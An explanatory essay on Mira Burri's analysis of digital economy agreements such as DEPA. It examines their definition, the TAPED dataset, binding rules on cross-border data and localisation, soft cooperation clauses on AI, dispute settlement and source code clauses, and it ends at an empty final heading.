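# Mira Burri on digital economy agreements as a model for governing data and AI

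## What a digital economy agreement is, and how Mira Burri defines it

A digital economy agreement is a stand-alone treaty between states that covers only digital matters, such as electronic invoices, the movement of data across borders or the protection of personal information. The best known is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in June 2020 and which other states can join. Australia and Singapore signed a Digital Economy Agreement that August. Before these agreements, most governments that made digital rules put them in one part of a general trade treaty.

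Mira Burri, professor of international economic and internet law at the University of Lucerne, asks whether digital economy agreements, a new kind of treaty, can keep up with technology better than the old kind. In *Digital Economy Agreements*, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer (2025) find the agreements flexible and forward-looking, but think it is too early to tell whether they change anything in practice, or whether they make the patchwork of digital rules better or worse.

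Burri has held the Lucerne chair since March 2021, according to the University of Lucerne's *Prof. Dr. Mira Burri*, and earlier led a project on digital technology and trade law at the World Trade Institute in Bern. From September 2021 to August 2026 she led Trade Law 4.0, a research project funded by the European Research Council. In 2025 she wrote two articles on these agreements with María Vásquez Callo-Müller, the project's postdoctoral fellow, and Anja Mesmer, a doctoral fellow, so the definition is the work of all three. The second article is *Understanding Digital Economy Agreements as a New Model of Trade Governance*.

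### Why trade treaties regulate data

A law about data can keep a foreign company out of a market, as a tariff can. Data localisation rules, which require data to be stored or processed inside a country, may force a company to rent servers in every country where it has customers. A company may also decide not to sell its software in a country that demands to see the source code. Trade negotiators therefore treat such laws as trade barriers, although the same laws may protect privacy or security.

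The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements set the basic rules of trade for most of the world, would be the natural place to settle the matter. But Burri (2021) recounts in *Data Flows and Global Trade Law* that the WTO adapted slowly and states turned to smaller groups. They used preferential trade agreements, treaties in which two or more states give each other better terms than they give everyone else. These agreements usually cover goods, services and intellectual property, and now often have a chapter on digital trade.

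One such chapter, in the CPTPP, became a widely copied model. Eleven states concluded this trans-Pacific trade agreement in 2018, after the United States had left an earlier version. The chapter protects the flow of data across borders, restricts data localisation and contains a source code clause, which bars a state from demanding a program's source code as a condition of market access.

In *Trade Law 4.0*, Burri (2023) describes the wider change as a move from trade law 2.0 to trade law 4.0. Trade law 2.0 deals with goods and services sold online. A typical question is whether a state may charge customs duty on a downloaded film. Trade law 4.0 regulates an economy built on data, so it must also cover privacy, competition between digital platforms and the governance of AI. Burri sees preferential trade agreements as laboratories in which states try out rules that the WTO might later adopt.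 The numbers play on "industry 4.0". On the University of Lucerne's page for the *Trade Law 4.0* project, the team complains that industry has reached 4.0 while trade rules "are grounded at 1.0".

### The TAPED dataset

Burri bases her claims about what is new in a treaty on a comparison with several hundred others. The comparison uses TAPED (Trade Agreement Provisions on Electronic Commerce and Data), a dataset her team began in 2017. It covers preferential trade agreements since 2000 and records digital rules wherever they occur in a treaty, including the chapters on intellectual property and the exceptions.

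Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller (2025) explain in *TAPED Codebook* how coders check each treaty against a list of 130 items, such as whether it has a source code clause. For most items, they enter 0 if the treaty has no such provision, 1 if the provision is soft and 2 if it is hard. A soft provision commits states only to try, to cooperate or to recognise something, so a breach is hard to show. The verb usually determines the score. "Shall" and "must" count as hard, while "promote" and "recognize the importance" count as soft. So does "shall endeavour", because "endeavour" weakens "shall". Coders treat a promise to cooperate as soft unless the treaty spells out an obligation with a specific framework and time. They record separately whether dispute settlement applies, that is, whether one party can bring another before mediators or arbitrators. A provision can therefore score 2 and still give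 the other party no legal remedy. The scores are based on the treaty's wording and don't measure whether governments comply.

Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller report that the latest version of *TAPED*, from September 2026, covers more than 467 agreements. The September 2025 codebook, which has a fuller breakdown, lists 477 agreements, of which 247 contain provisions on digital trade and 149 have a chapter on it. The older total is not smaller, probably because it includes treaties whose text was not yet public.

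Rules on data are much rarer than digital provisions in general. In *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law*, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler (2024) analysed the 432 agreements in the November 2023 dataset and found provisions on cross-border data flows in 49, data localisation in 32 and source code in 23. Most ordinary trade agreements therefore did not cover these issues, which digital economy agreements routinely address.

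### Separate talks, wide coverage

The 2025 article defines a digital economy agreement by how it is negotiated and what it covers. The parties hold separate talks on digital matters alone, which Burri and colleagues call the feature that unites all the agreements. The resulting text can stand alone, as DEPA does, or become part of an older trade agreement, as most of the others do. A digital economy agreement also covers a broad range of issues in the data economy, including some that are not yet ready for binding rules. For these, the parties write soft law. Burri and colleagues borrow the term "issue-labelling" for this practice of naming a subject in a treaty so that governments have a place to discuss it before they know what they would be willing to promise.

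Other writers define digital economy agreements more broadly than Burri because they omit her condition on how the parties negotiate. The Singapore law firm Allen & Gledhill (2021) describes a digital economy agreement as a treaty that establishes digital trade rules and digital economy collaborations. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* selects agreements by content alone and counts twelve with extensive digital provisions up to 2023, three of them led by the United States.

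An ordinary trade negotiation covers many subjects at once, and governments trade concessions across them. A government may accept a rule on paperless customs documents only in return for a larger sugar quota, and if the sugar talks fail, the digital rule may fail too. A digital economy agreement covers only digital subjects, so specialists can negotiate them one by one without pressure from farm lobbies. Burri and colleagues think this "likely explains" why these agreements cover more digital subjects than ordinary trade treaties do, and why states concluded them quickly. They cite the legal scholars Joo Hyoung Lee and David Collins, who reached a similar view of DEPA.

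Talks on DEPA opened in May 2019 and the parties signed thirteen months later, which fits the argument that digital-only agreements are quicker to negotiate. But the three founders were small, open economies that wanted much the same thing, and all three had already agreed to the CPTPP, with its digital chapter, in 2018. They might have moved fast in any format. Leaving out goods such as sugar also makes bargaining harder. Negotiators can sometimes win over a government that dislikes a binding rule on data by conceding something else, but in digital-only talks they have little else to offer. That may be one reason most of the novel provisions are soft, though Burri and colleagues attribute the softness to subjects that are not yet ready for a treaty.

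A second drawback is legal. WTO members must in principle extend to all other members any advantage they grant to one. Free trade agreements are exempt, but an agreement on goods must cover "substantially all the trade" between its parties, and one on services must have substantial sectoral coverage. In the 2024 article, Burri and colleagues doubt that DEPA and a 2019 agreement between the United States and Japan can meet either test, because they cover only digital trade. The parties had notified neither agreement to the WTO by November 2023. An agreement that amends an older free trade agreement is more likely to qualify for the exemption.

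### What the length of DEPA shows

Burri and colleagues compare DEPA with the electronic commerce chapter of the CPTPP to show how much further the new treaties go. DEPA has 65 provisions and 10,887 words, while the chapter has 18 provisions and 2,706 words. DEPA is about four times as long almost entirely because it has more provisions. Its average provision is about 167 words, compared with 150 in the CPTPP chapter.

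Part of the gap comes from format. The CPTPP chapter sits inside a large treaty that has separate chapters for dispute settlement, general exceptions and final clauses. DEPA stands alone and must supply these itself. Five of its 16 modules (its thematic parts) deal with institutions, transparency, disputes, exceptions and final provisions, and a fairer comparison would leave them out. A word count also doesn't distinguish a ban from a promise to exchange views. The CPTPP chapter is shorter but in one respect stricter, because it has a source code clause and DEPA has none. The figures support the claim that DEPA covers more subjects, but not that it binds its parties more tightly.

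### Ten agreements and some hard cases

By November 2025, Burri and colleagues had counted ten digital economy agreements with a public text, six of them in force. The dates below are theirs, except the date DEPA entered into force, which comes from the governments concerned.

| Agreement | Signed | In force (as of November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States–Japan | 7 October 2019 | 1 January 2020 |
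| DEPA (Chile, New Zealand, Singapore) | 12 June 2020 | 7 January 2021 for New Zealand and Singapore; 23 November 2021 for Chile |
| Australia–Singapore | 6 August 2020 | 8 December 2020 |
| United Kingdom–Singapore | 25 February 2022 | 14 June 2022 |
| Korea–Singapore | 21 November 2022 | 14 January 2023 |
| United Kingdom–Ukraine | 20 March 2023 | 1 September 2024 |
| Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area | adopted 18 February 2024 | no |
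| European Union–Korea | talks concluded 10 March 2025 | no |
| European Union–Singapore | 7 May 2025 | no |
| EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland)–Singapore | 25 September 2025 | no |

Singapore is a party to six of the ten treaties. A treaty's title does not reliably show whether it belongs to the group, since several are called digital trade agreements and the one between Korea and Singapore is called a "Digital Partnership Agreement".

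Sources differ on DEPA's dates. A comparison table in the 2025 article puts the signature in 2019, the year the talks began, but the article's notes correctly give 12 June 2020. *Electronic Signing of Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (2020), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, reports that the ministers signed by videoconference on that day, and the *Overview of the DEPA* from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade gives the same date in New Zealand time. *The Digital Economy Association Agreement (DEPA) enters into force in Chile* (2021), from Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 11 June because of the time difference. The article's notes give only 23 November 2021 for entry into force, which is the date for Chile. The treaty had bound Singapore and New Zealand since 7 January of that year, as the Singapore ministry's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement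 Enters into Force* (2020) had announced. The agreement between Australia and Singapore, though signed later, therefore took effect before DEPA.

The 2019 agreement between the United States and Japan, the first on the list, meets the procedural condition because the two countries negotiated it outside any larger trade treaty. But it has nothing on AI, digital identities or paperless trading, and it is the only one of the ten without dispute settlement. Burri and colleagues concede that it stays close to an ordinary digital trade chapter and does not fully show the features of a digital economy agreement, but they still count it as "technically" the first. It also slightly weakens the sugar-quota argument, since separate talks did not lead to wide coverage in this case.

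Burri and colleagues leave the electronic commerce agreements of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the South American bloc Mercosur off their list of digital economy agreements. They admit that one could argue for including the two, which deal only with digital trade, but neither has the expansive and innovative coverage they expect. The 2021 Mercosur agreement does have binding rules on data flows and data localisation, according to their 2024 article. It lacks the newer subjects, but so does the agreement between the United States and Japan. The agreement between the European Union and Korea also has no provisions on AI, competition in the data economy or digital identities, yet they list it without reservation.

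Whether an agreement is broad enough is therefore a matter of judgement, and the authors apply the condition unevenly. Applying it strictly would remove at least two of the ten agreements. Dropping it would add the ASEAN and Mercosur agreements, bringing the total to at least twelve. The classification has also changed. The 2024 article named five digital economy agreements and left out the one the United Kingdom and Ukraine signed in March 2023, which the 2025 article includes.

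The deals that the United States signed with Malaysia and Cambodia on 26 October 2025 are easier to classify. They contain only a limited selection of digital provisions, as part of a package on reciprocal trade. They fail both conditions, and Burri and colleagues exclude them. More such deals have followed, and CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a survey by an association of technology companies, sorts their digital provisions under headings that include data flows, digital taxes and source code. Digital economy agreements cover some of the same subjects. The deals use the method that Burri warns about in her sugar example, which evidently still produces digital commitments for a government with tariffs to bargain with.

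## Modular design and binding rules on data

DEPA has 16 modules where an ordinary trade agreement has chapters. Ten cover one subject each: trade facilitation, digital products, data, the wider trust environment (mostly cybersecurity), consumer trust, digital identities, emerging technologies, innovation, small businesses and digital inclusion. The rest contain definitions and legal mechanisms. Burri and colleagues think this structure lets other states either join the whole agreement or write some of its modules into other treaties.

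### Joining DEPA and copying from it

The modular design of the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* does not let a state join only the modules it likes. Under Article 16.4 of the text that Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry publishes, a new member accedes to "this Agreement", on terms that the existing parties agree. A Joint Committee of all the parties approves the terms by consensus and gives the candidate a period in which to accept them. A party can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but it cannot withdraw from individual modules.

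New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade wrote in its *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement National Interest Analysis* (2020) that newcomers must meet the existing level of commitments. The words "on terms to be agreed" may allow a transition period or a special arrangement on one article, but a newcomer would still become a party to all 16 modules. Costa Rica joined this way in September 2026. According to *Dictamen Afirmativo Mayoria* (2026), a committee report from its parliament, the bill covered DEPA, a 2023 protocol amending it, and the Joint Committee's decision to admit the country.

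Governments can copy a DEPA module into another treaty without permission. They often borrow each other's treaty language, and DEPA has no clause about copying its modules. According to the New Zealand analysis, each module could influence wider rules. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade now reports that the country has "built on" DEPA in its trade agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom, which is a weaker claim than saying it copied a module.

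Burri and colleagues provide better evidence in a table that compares DEPA, article by article, with 13 other texts. Eight are digital economy agreements, four are ordinary trade agreements and one is the proposed WTO agreement on electronic commerce. None of the 13 contains all of DEPA's module on emerging technologies or all of its module on innovation, because none has a counterpart to the first module's article on government procurement or the second's article on the public domain. However, six of the eight digital economy agreements have an article on AI and five have one on data innovation, which are also topics in those modules.

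Even single definitions appear in more than one agreement. The upgraded trade agreement between China and ASEAN, in the text from China's Ministry of Commerce, defines an electronic payment in the same words as DEPA, then adds an exclusion for some central bank services. Singapore belongs to both agreements and may have carried the wording over, or both texts may draw on an older source. Either way, governments seem to borrow individual clauses, which they could do just as well from a treaty divided into chapters rather than modules.

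### Four legal forms

The other digital economy agreements are not modular. Burri and colleagues sort the ten agreements into four legal forms. An agreement's form determines where a state must look for exceptions and for a way to settle disputes.

DEPA is a stand-alone agreement, but it has to coexist with other treaties. In Article 1.2, the parties affirm their existing rights and obligations under other agreements, including those of the WTO. If a party thinks DEPA conflicts with another agreement, the parties concerned must consult.

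A digital agreement can instead amend an older trade agreement. The UK government's *UK Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement* (2023), for example, replaces the electronic commerce section of the two countries' existing agreement. The new rules become part of the older treaty and are subject to its general exceptions. Burri and colleagues presume that the older treaty's dispute settlement also applies unless the parties have excluded it. Amending an older treaty can weaken the digital rules, because in some treaties the chapter on services or intellectual property prevails over them.

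Singapore often combines an amendment of this kind with memoranda of understanding, which are written arrangements that are not legally binding. It signed nine with Australia, on subjects that include AI, electronic invoicing, data protection and digital identity. It has seven with the United Kingdom and three with Korea. This group has no sharp boundary, since Article 12.5 of DEPA also allows the parties to set out their cooperation in separate memoranda.

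The African Continental Free Trade Area uses binding annexes instead. Its Digital Trade Protocol has eight, on subjects such as digital identities, payments and data transfers, and Article 46 makes them an integral part of the treaty. The annex on rules of origin defines digital content and digital platforms (AfCFTA, 2025). Burri and colleagues explain that it also sets the criteria for which platforms and content count as African, and so for who qualifies for preferential treatment. A memorandum would suit such rules poorly, because a company denied the preference would have no legal text to rely on.

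### What memoranda of understanding add

A memorandum takes effect without ratification, the often slow procedure by which a state formally accepts a treaty, so officials can start work at once and adapt when the technology changes. Burri and colleagues cite the trade policy analyst Deborah Elms, who sees memoranda as a platform for communication and cooperation as circumstances change.

Some of the memoranda cover the same ground as the treaty they accompany. Australia and Singapore, for example, have both a treaty article and a memorandum on electronic invoicing. Burri and colleagues suggest that the governments wanted an additional channel. This could be a sensible division of labour, with the treaty committing the two states to compatible systems and the memorandum letting their agencies work out which technical standard to use and when to test it.

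In a 2024 study of a possible agreement between the European Union and Singapore, Elms nevertheless found it unclear how memoranda would support digital trade, and Burri and colleagues agree. A government can stop acting on a memorandum without breaking any law, so the number of memoranda a country has signed is weak evidence of work done. To judge the memorandum on invoicing, a researcher would need to know how many companies send invoices through the linked systems and how many would have done so without it.

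### DEPA's rules on data transfers and localisation

Module 4 of DEPA, on data, contains some of the strictest language in the treaty. Article 4.2 requires each party to have a legal framework that protects personal information. The next two articles limit that framework and other national laws. Under Article 4.3, each party "shall allow" the transfer of information across borders, including personal information, when a covered person needs it for business. In treaties like this, a covered person is broadly an investor or a service supplier from another party. Under Article 4.4, a party may not insist that a covered person use servers inside the country, or place its own there, in order to do business in that market.

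In 2020, however, neither article bound the parties. They put the rules in quotation marks, after a sentence in which they only "affirm their level of commitments" on the subject. Annex 14-A excluded both articles from dispute settlement, along with those on non-discrimination between digital products and on products that use cryptography. Annex I stated that the four articles create no rights or obligations between the parties. Neither restriction applied to Article 4.2, so a party could take another to arbitration for having no privacy law, but not for blocking data transfers.

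The three founders signed a protocol to DEPA on 15 July 2023, and it took effect for all of them on 19 March 2024, according to New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade in *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*. Burri and colleagues explain that Article 8 of the protocol ends the application of Annex 14-A, which brings the four articles under dispute settlement. (Their main text lists source code among the subjects affected, but their notes correctly list cryptography instead.) Ending the application of Annex 14-A would achieve little if Annex I still applied, because arbitrators cannot find a breach of a rule that creates no obligation. The New Zealand record describes the protocol as reinforcing the "legal certainty and enforceability" of key rules, which suggests that the parties dealt with both problems.

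Burri and colleagues write that the protocol does not substantively alter the agreement. That may be fair for the subjects covered, but the protocol turns a statement without legal effect into an enforceable duty, which is a large change.

### How a dispute would run

Only governments can bring a case under DEPA, so a company that cannot move its data has to persuade its own government to act. That government first requests consultations. If these do not resolve the dispute, normally within 60 days, it can request a tribunal of three arbitrators. They have 150 days after the last of them is appointed to present an initial report, and usually 30 more to present the final report. A state that loses should remove the offending measure, with 15 months as a guideline.

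If the losing state does not comply and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winning state may suspend benefits of equivalent effect. Under an ordinary trade agreement, it could raise tariffs on the other state's exports. DEPA has no tariff cuts to withdraw, and a footnote limits retaliation to concessions under DEPA itself. The winning state might therefore have to restrict data transfers, which would also hurt its own companies. A complaining state would often do better to use Article 14.7, which lets it choose another trade agreement as the forum if both states belong to that agreement and the dispute also arises under it. For DEPA's founders, that could be the CPTPP, which includes tariff cuts.

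### Why the data rules became binding

Burri and colleagues conclude from the protocol that digital economy agreements can move towards more binding rules "as issues mature" and policymakers understand them better. If this is right, it is a strong argument for starting with soft law.

The history of these rules supports a simpler explanation. They were not new in 2020. In an analysis that year, New Zealand described DEPA's legal obligations as "already captured" by its other agreements, including the CPTPP, and named the CPTPP as the highest level of commitment the three founders had made on cryptography and digital products. The CPTPP already bound New Zealand and Singapore, but Chile had only signed it, and its Senate did not approve it until 11 October 2022, by 27 votes to 10, as El Maule Informa reported in *Acuerdo de TPP11 fue despachado por el Senado*. In a list of the country's trade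 agreements, Chile's Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2024) dates DEPA to 2021 and the CPTPP to 2023.

The founders signed the DEPA protocol that same year. While Chile was still outside the CPTPP, a binding data rule in DEPA would have committed it to a duty its Senate had not yet accepted elsewhere. Once Chile had joined, the three states already owed each other much the same duties, so they gave up little by repeating them in DEPA. This is inferred from the dates, and no official account confirms it, but it explains the timing better than a change in what officials knew about data transfers.

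New Zealand and Singapore also belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which 15 Asia-Pacific states, including China, signed in 2020. Its rule on data transfers gives each state discretion over the public policy exception and excludes dispute settlement, "perhaps in response to China's wishes", according to an article from the Japan Economic Foundation. Within a few years, the two countries thus accepted an enforceable rule in one treaty and an unenforceable one in another. How binding a rule becomes seems to depend at least as much on who is negotiating as on how well they understand the subject.

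Some evidence supports Burri's view. The protocol also contains new provisions on the rights of indigenous people, particularly Māori, so the governments did reconsider something in the three years after DEPA. The change affected later members such as Korea, which joined DEPA in May 2024 without being in the CPTPP and so took on the data rules in their enforceable form. But the subjects that were new in 2020, such as digital identities and AI, are not among the four that the protocol made enforceable. A convincing case of issues maturing would be a rule on one of these newer subjects that started as non-binding and became binding with no earlier treaty to copy.

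### The exception test applied to health records

A binding rule on data still leaves a state some regulatory autonomy, the freedom to make its own rules in the public interest. Articles 4.3 and 4.4 contain the same exception, which lets a party restrict transfers or require local storage to achieve a legitimate public policy objective. The party must not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and the restriction must be no greater than required to achieve the objective.

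If a DEPA party required all clinics to keep patients' records on servers in the country and banned them from sending copies abroad, the treaty would apply to only part of the law. Article 1.1 excludes information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else processes on its behalf, so public hospitals' records are exempt even if a private contractor stores them. It also excludes most rules on financial services, which probably exempts health insurers' records. The law would conflict with both articles when applied to the records of private clinics and telemedicine companies, so the government would need the exception for those records.

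The government could easily name a legitimate objective, such as patient confidentiality or access to records in an emergency. Its application of the law would look fair if the same rule bound domestic and foreign clinics, but not if a favoured local company could keep its backups overseas. If a minister had promoted the law as a boost for domestic data centres, the other side could cite that as evidence of a disguised restriction.

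The government would find it hardest to show that the law restricts no more than it has to. If the purpose is emergency access, a copy in the country is enough, and banning copies abroad adds nothing. If the purpose is confidentiality, the complaining state could propose encryption, patient consent or transfers only to countries with comparable privacy laws. The government might answer that encryption does not help once a foreign doctor has opened the file, or that a foreign court could order a company to hand over its keys. So a requirement to keep one copy at home would probably survive, but a complete ban on sending records abroad would be much harder to defend.

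The government would have other defences. DEPA incorporates the WTO's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary to protect health, and it lets a party take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. How arbitrators would weigh these defences is uncertain. *Data Flows Obligations and Exceptions in the EU* (2024), a trade law blog post about the EU–New Zealand agreement, leaves open how much the many differences in wording would matter in a dispute over data flows.

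The two EU digital trade agreements give examples of legitimate objectives, from public order to online safety, and let the parties review the data rules within three years. These examples should make a defence easier to prepare, since a government can point to its objective in the text.

The African protocol is the only one of the ten agreements without a general exception, and it has no security exception either. A state could still defend a law on health records under the specific exception in the protocol's article on data transfers. It would have more difficulty defending a ban on violent foreign games if the ban conflicted with an article that had no exception of its own. Burri and colleagues cite the legal scholar Franziska Sucker, who warns that the gap may leave African states limited room to support young digital industries. A general exception on the WTO model might not help much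 with that, because its list of permitted aims includes public morals and health but not industrial development. The protocol does have an article on the right to regulate, but Burri and colleagues consider the legal value of such clauses debatable.

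## Cooperation clauses on AI and emerging technologies

DEPA's article on AI is about 150 words long and requires very little of governments. In Article 8.2 of the *Text of the DEPA* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, the parties "recognise" that AI is spreading through the digital economy and that frameworks for its ethical use and governance are important. They also "acknowledge" the benefits of understanding each other's frameworks and eventually aligning them, but neither verb requires them to act. The duties are in the last two paragraphs, where the parties "shall endeavour" to promote the adoption of such frameworks and, when adopting them, to consider internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values.

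The article does not define AI or specify who should adopt a framework. A government could comply by publishing a voluntary guide for companies. AI is the only subject in the module on which every duty is merely to endeavour. Other articles are a little firmer. The parties "shall promote" cooperation between companies on financial technology, and they "shall undertake" cooperation on government procurement to understand the effects of digital purchasing.

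### Later versions of the AI clause

The Australia–Singapore agreement, signed two months after DEPA, uses a stronger verb. Under Article 31 of *Digital Economy*, the treaty text from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the two countries "shall cooperate" on AI. They are to share research and industry practices, promote responsible use, and encourage commercial opportunities and collaboration between researchers and industry. They do so in accordance with their own policies, so each government decides how much to do. For governance frameworks, the article uses the weaker "shall endeavour" and names no principles. Because Article 31 sets no timetable, the commitment to cooperate would still count as soft under the TAPED coding rules. However, a government that refused all contact on AI would find that harder to defend under this article than under DEPA's.

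Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compared the AI provisions of five trade agreements. The provisions run from 150 to 350 words. They found that the agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore had the broadest coverage. It encourages a risk-based approach to regulation and the exchange of information on laws and enforcement, and it covers cooperation on unintended bias, algorithmic transparency and the joint testing of AI systems. The Korea–Singapore agreement is closer to the Australian one and copies its opening statement on the importance of AI word for word. Li and Tanita judge the provisions in all five agreements to be soft.

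The EFTA–Singapore and United Kingdom–Ukraine agreements also have AI articles. According to Burri and colleagues, AI provisions in digital economy agreements typically emphasise cooperation on ethical and governance frameworks.

The list of common features at first attributes provisions on AI to every digital economy agreement except the one between the United States and Japan, which would make nine of the ten. The same entry then corrects this overstatement, since the EU–Singapore agreement only mentions AI in an article on cooperation and the EU–Korea agreement has nothing on it. That leaves seven, including the African protocol, whose article on emerging and advanced technologies does not name AI. Six agreements therefore have an article expressly about AI, and Singapore is a party to five of them.

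### How a dispute over AI would go

DEPA's AI article has always been open to dispute settlement, unlike the data rules that became enforceable only under the 2023 protocol. But a complaint about AI would be very hard to win, because "recognise" and "acknowledge" create no obligation for a tribunal to act on, and "shall endeavour" creates only a duty to try. The accused government could cite a guideline, a pilot project or a speech at an international conference as evidence that it had tried. It would probably lose only if it had done nothing or had worked against the adoption of any framework. Even then, the winning state could suspend only benefits equivalent to its loss, and the loss from another government's failure to promote a framework is nearly impossible to calculate.

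DEPA's article on digital identities suggests that the drafters thought "shall endeavour" had some legal weight. Under that article, the parties shall endeavour to make their identity systems compatible, with an exception for measures taken for a legitimate public policy objective. There would be little reason to add an exception to a duty with no legal weight. The AI article has no such exception.

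DEPA's general provisions create firmer duties on AI than the AI article does, but these duties require openness and leave a government free to keep almost any AI policy. Under Article 13.2, a party must promptly publish its laws and regulations on any matter the treaty covers, including AI. Article 12.5 requires each party to report its plans and progress at every Joint Committee meeting. If two parties disagree about how the AI article applies, one can request information in writing and the other must reply within 20 days.

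Burri and colleagues presume that disputes under the Australia–Singapore agreement go through the older treaty it amends. A complaint about a refusal to cooperate on AI would be easier to frame there, but the reference to each country's own policies gives the accused government an obvious defence.

### Memoranda on AI and the African annex

Singapore has memoranda of understanding on AI with Australia and Korea, and one on emerging technologies with the United Kingdom. The parties cannot bring a case over any of them. Burri and colleagues list the memoranda by subject but do not examine what officials did under each one. A memorandum would have had a practical effect if, for example, regulators in both countries came to accept the same safety test for an AI system.

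One of the binding annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area's Digital Trade Protocol covers emerging and advanced technologies. Under Article 45 of the protocol, the trade area's dispute settlement rules also apply. In form, the annex is the strongest instrument on AI in any of the ten agreements.

However, a binding instrument can still contain weak obligations. If a provision in an annex only requires states to endeavour to do something, a breach is as hard to show as under DEPA. The protocol also needs 22 ratifications to enter into force, and it was not yet in force as of November 2025.

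### The case for starting with soft clauses

The AI clauses are a clear example of what Burri and colleagues call issue-labelling, a term they take from a 2019 article by Robert Wolfe on privacy and e-commerce in two trade agreements. They also cite Dan Ciuriak, who argues that not every issue in the data economy is ready for a treaty. What officials learn from discussing AI under a soft clause can later support firmer rules. Soft clauses have an advantage over memoranda because they are already part of a treaty and the parties can upgrade them.

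The speed of change in AI supports this argument. The founders signed DEPA in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. A detailed binding rule from that time would have been written for earlier systems, and the parties would have needed each other's consent to change it. A promise to consider fairness and transparency has remained more relevant because it is general.

It is harder to show that the learning has led to firmer rules. Li and Tanita compare agreements signed between June 2020 and February 2022, and the Korean one of November 2022. Over that period the clauses came to cover more subjects, but none became a hard obligation. None of the later texts repeats all four principles in DEPA's article. The additional subjects may also reflect British preferences more than shared learning. For instance, only two of the five agreements include risk-based regulation, the United Kingdom–Singapore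 agreement and the United Kingdom–New Zealand trade agreement, which were signed in the same month.

The DEPA protocol does not settle whether AI rules can harden, although Burri and colleagues offer it as evidence that soft rules can. Unlike the data rules, the AI article was never excluded from dispute settlement, and it is weak because its verbs require little of governments. Hardening it would mean negotiating a new text, and the difficult part would be agreeing on what governments must do.

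### Few agreements and fewer authors

Articles on AI remain rare in trade agreements, according to Inter Press Service's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025), which traces the first mention of AI to the 2019 agreement between China and Mauritius. Li and Tanita found AI provisions in five of the 214 agreements with provisions on digital trade. Their count, which runs to November 2023, omits the United Kingdom–Ukraine agreement signed in March 2023. It also includes the United Kingdom–New Zealand agreement, which mentions AI only as an example of an emerging technology. AI provisions would still be rare after any plausible correction to the count.

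Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, argue that a few countries set the templates for these provisions and most others adopt them. They studied 16 agreements involving 50 countries and scored each from 1 to 5 on how prominently the treaty sets out a rule, whether the rule is in the main text or somewhere less central, and how binding its wording is. They found that agreements converge faster on which subjects to cover than on how strictly to regulate them. Rules on data flows and data localisation are often binding, while those on open government data and domestic data infrastructure are weak and scattered.

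This is a serious objection to the idea that governments learn through treaties, because those that learn most are the ones that negotiate the text. Governments that join later accept what others wrote, as Costa Rica did when it joined DEPA, whose AI article three other countries had drafted six years earlier.

The index is weaker evidence about AI clauses than its title suggests. Khorana and Mahate score data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities and domestic data infrastructure. These all affect AI, but none is an article on AI governance. A high score also shows only that a country accepted strong commitments, not that it wrote them. Singapore is a party to five of the six agreements with AI articles, and Korea and Singapore copied a sentence from the Australian treaty. These facts are more direct evidence that a few countries supply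 the templates.

How much this matters depends on how binding the rule is. A country that adopts a "shall endeavour" clause that others drafted gives up almost no regulatory autonomy. Costa Rica gave up more when it accepted DEPA's enforceable rules on data transfers, which it also had no part in drafting.

### Binding rules that affect AI

The rules with the most legal force over AI often do not mention it. AI developers need data to train their systems and may run them on servers abroad, so rules on data transfers and localisation affect them directly. Rules against discrimination can also affect them. Article 6 of the Australia–Singapore agreement bars either country from treating the other's digital products, defined to include computer programs, less favourably than similar products. If Australia required safety tests only for imported AI software, Singapore could challenge the requirement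 as discrimination. It could not use Article 6 to challenge a government grant to Australian developers, because the article exempts subsidies.

eTrade for all's *Digital Trade Law in the Age of AI* (2026) announced a June workshop on this tension, which Burri's Trade Law 4.0 project organised with the University of Zurich. The organisers expected the rapid advance of AI to challenge the current approach to digital trade rules, as governments seek more control over AI while trying to keep markets open.

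Source code clauses show the conflict most clearly. Suppose Singapore's health regulator wants to inspect the source code of a foreign AI system that reads X-rays before it lets private clinics buy the system. DEPA has no source code clause, so it would not prevent this. But Singapore gains little freedom in practice, because the CPTPP, to which Chile and New Zealand also belong, has such a clause, as does the Korea–Singapore agreement.

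If the developer is Australian, Article 28 of the Australia–Singapore agreement applies. Paragraph 1 bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person of the other country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The paragraph appears to prohibit a rule that no AI system may go on sale until its developer hands over the code.

The regulator's best defence is paragraph 2, which lets a government agency, regulatory body or court require a developer to make source code available for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or proceeding. The agency must have safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Paragraph 2 does not require the product to be on sale already or the regulator to suspect a fault, so Singapore could argue that its check is an "inspection" or "examination".

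Australia might reply that if every routine approval counts as an examination, the exception would leave little of the rule. Singapore would have a good answer, because the rule would still stop a government from forcing a developer to give its code to a local partner or a rival, and would still apply to an agency without proper safeguards. A targeted review by the health regulator would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge, much better than a demand that every developer deposit its code with a ministry.

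Other provisions would help the regulator too:

- It can order changes to source code that are necessary to comply with a law consistent with the treaty.
- A public hospital can ask for the code when it buys the system, because the chapter does not apply to government procurement.
- The treaty incorporates the WTO's general exceptions, including the one for measures necessary to protect health.

Unlike the articles on data transfers and localisation, however, Article 28 has no exception of its own for any legitimate public policy objective.

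### Source code clauses and AI audits

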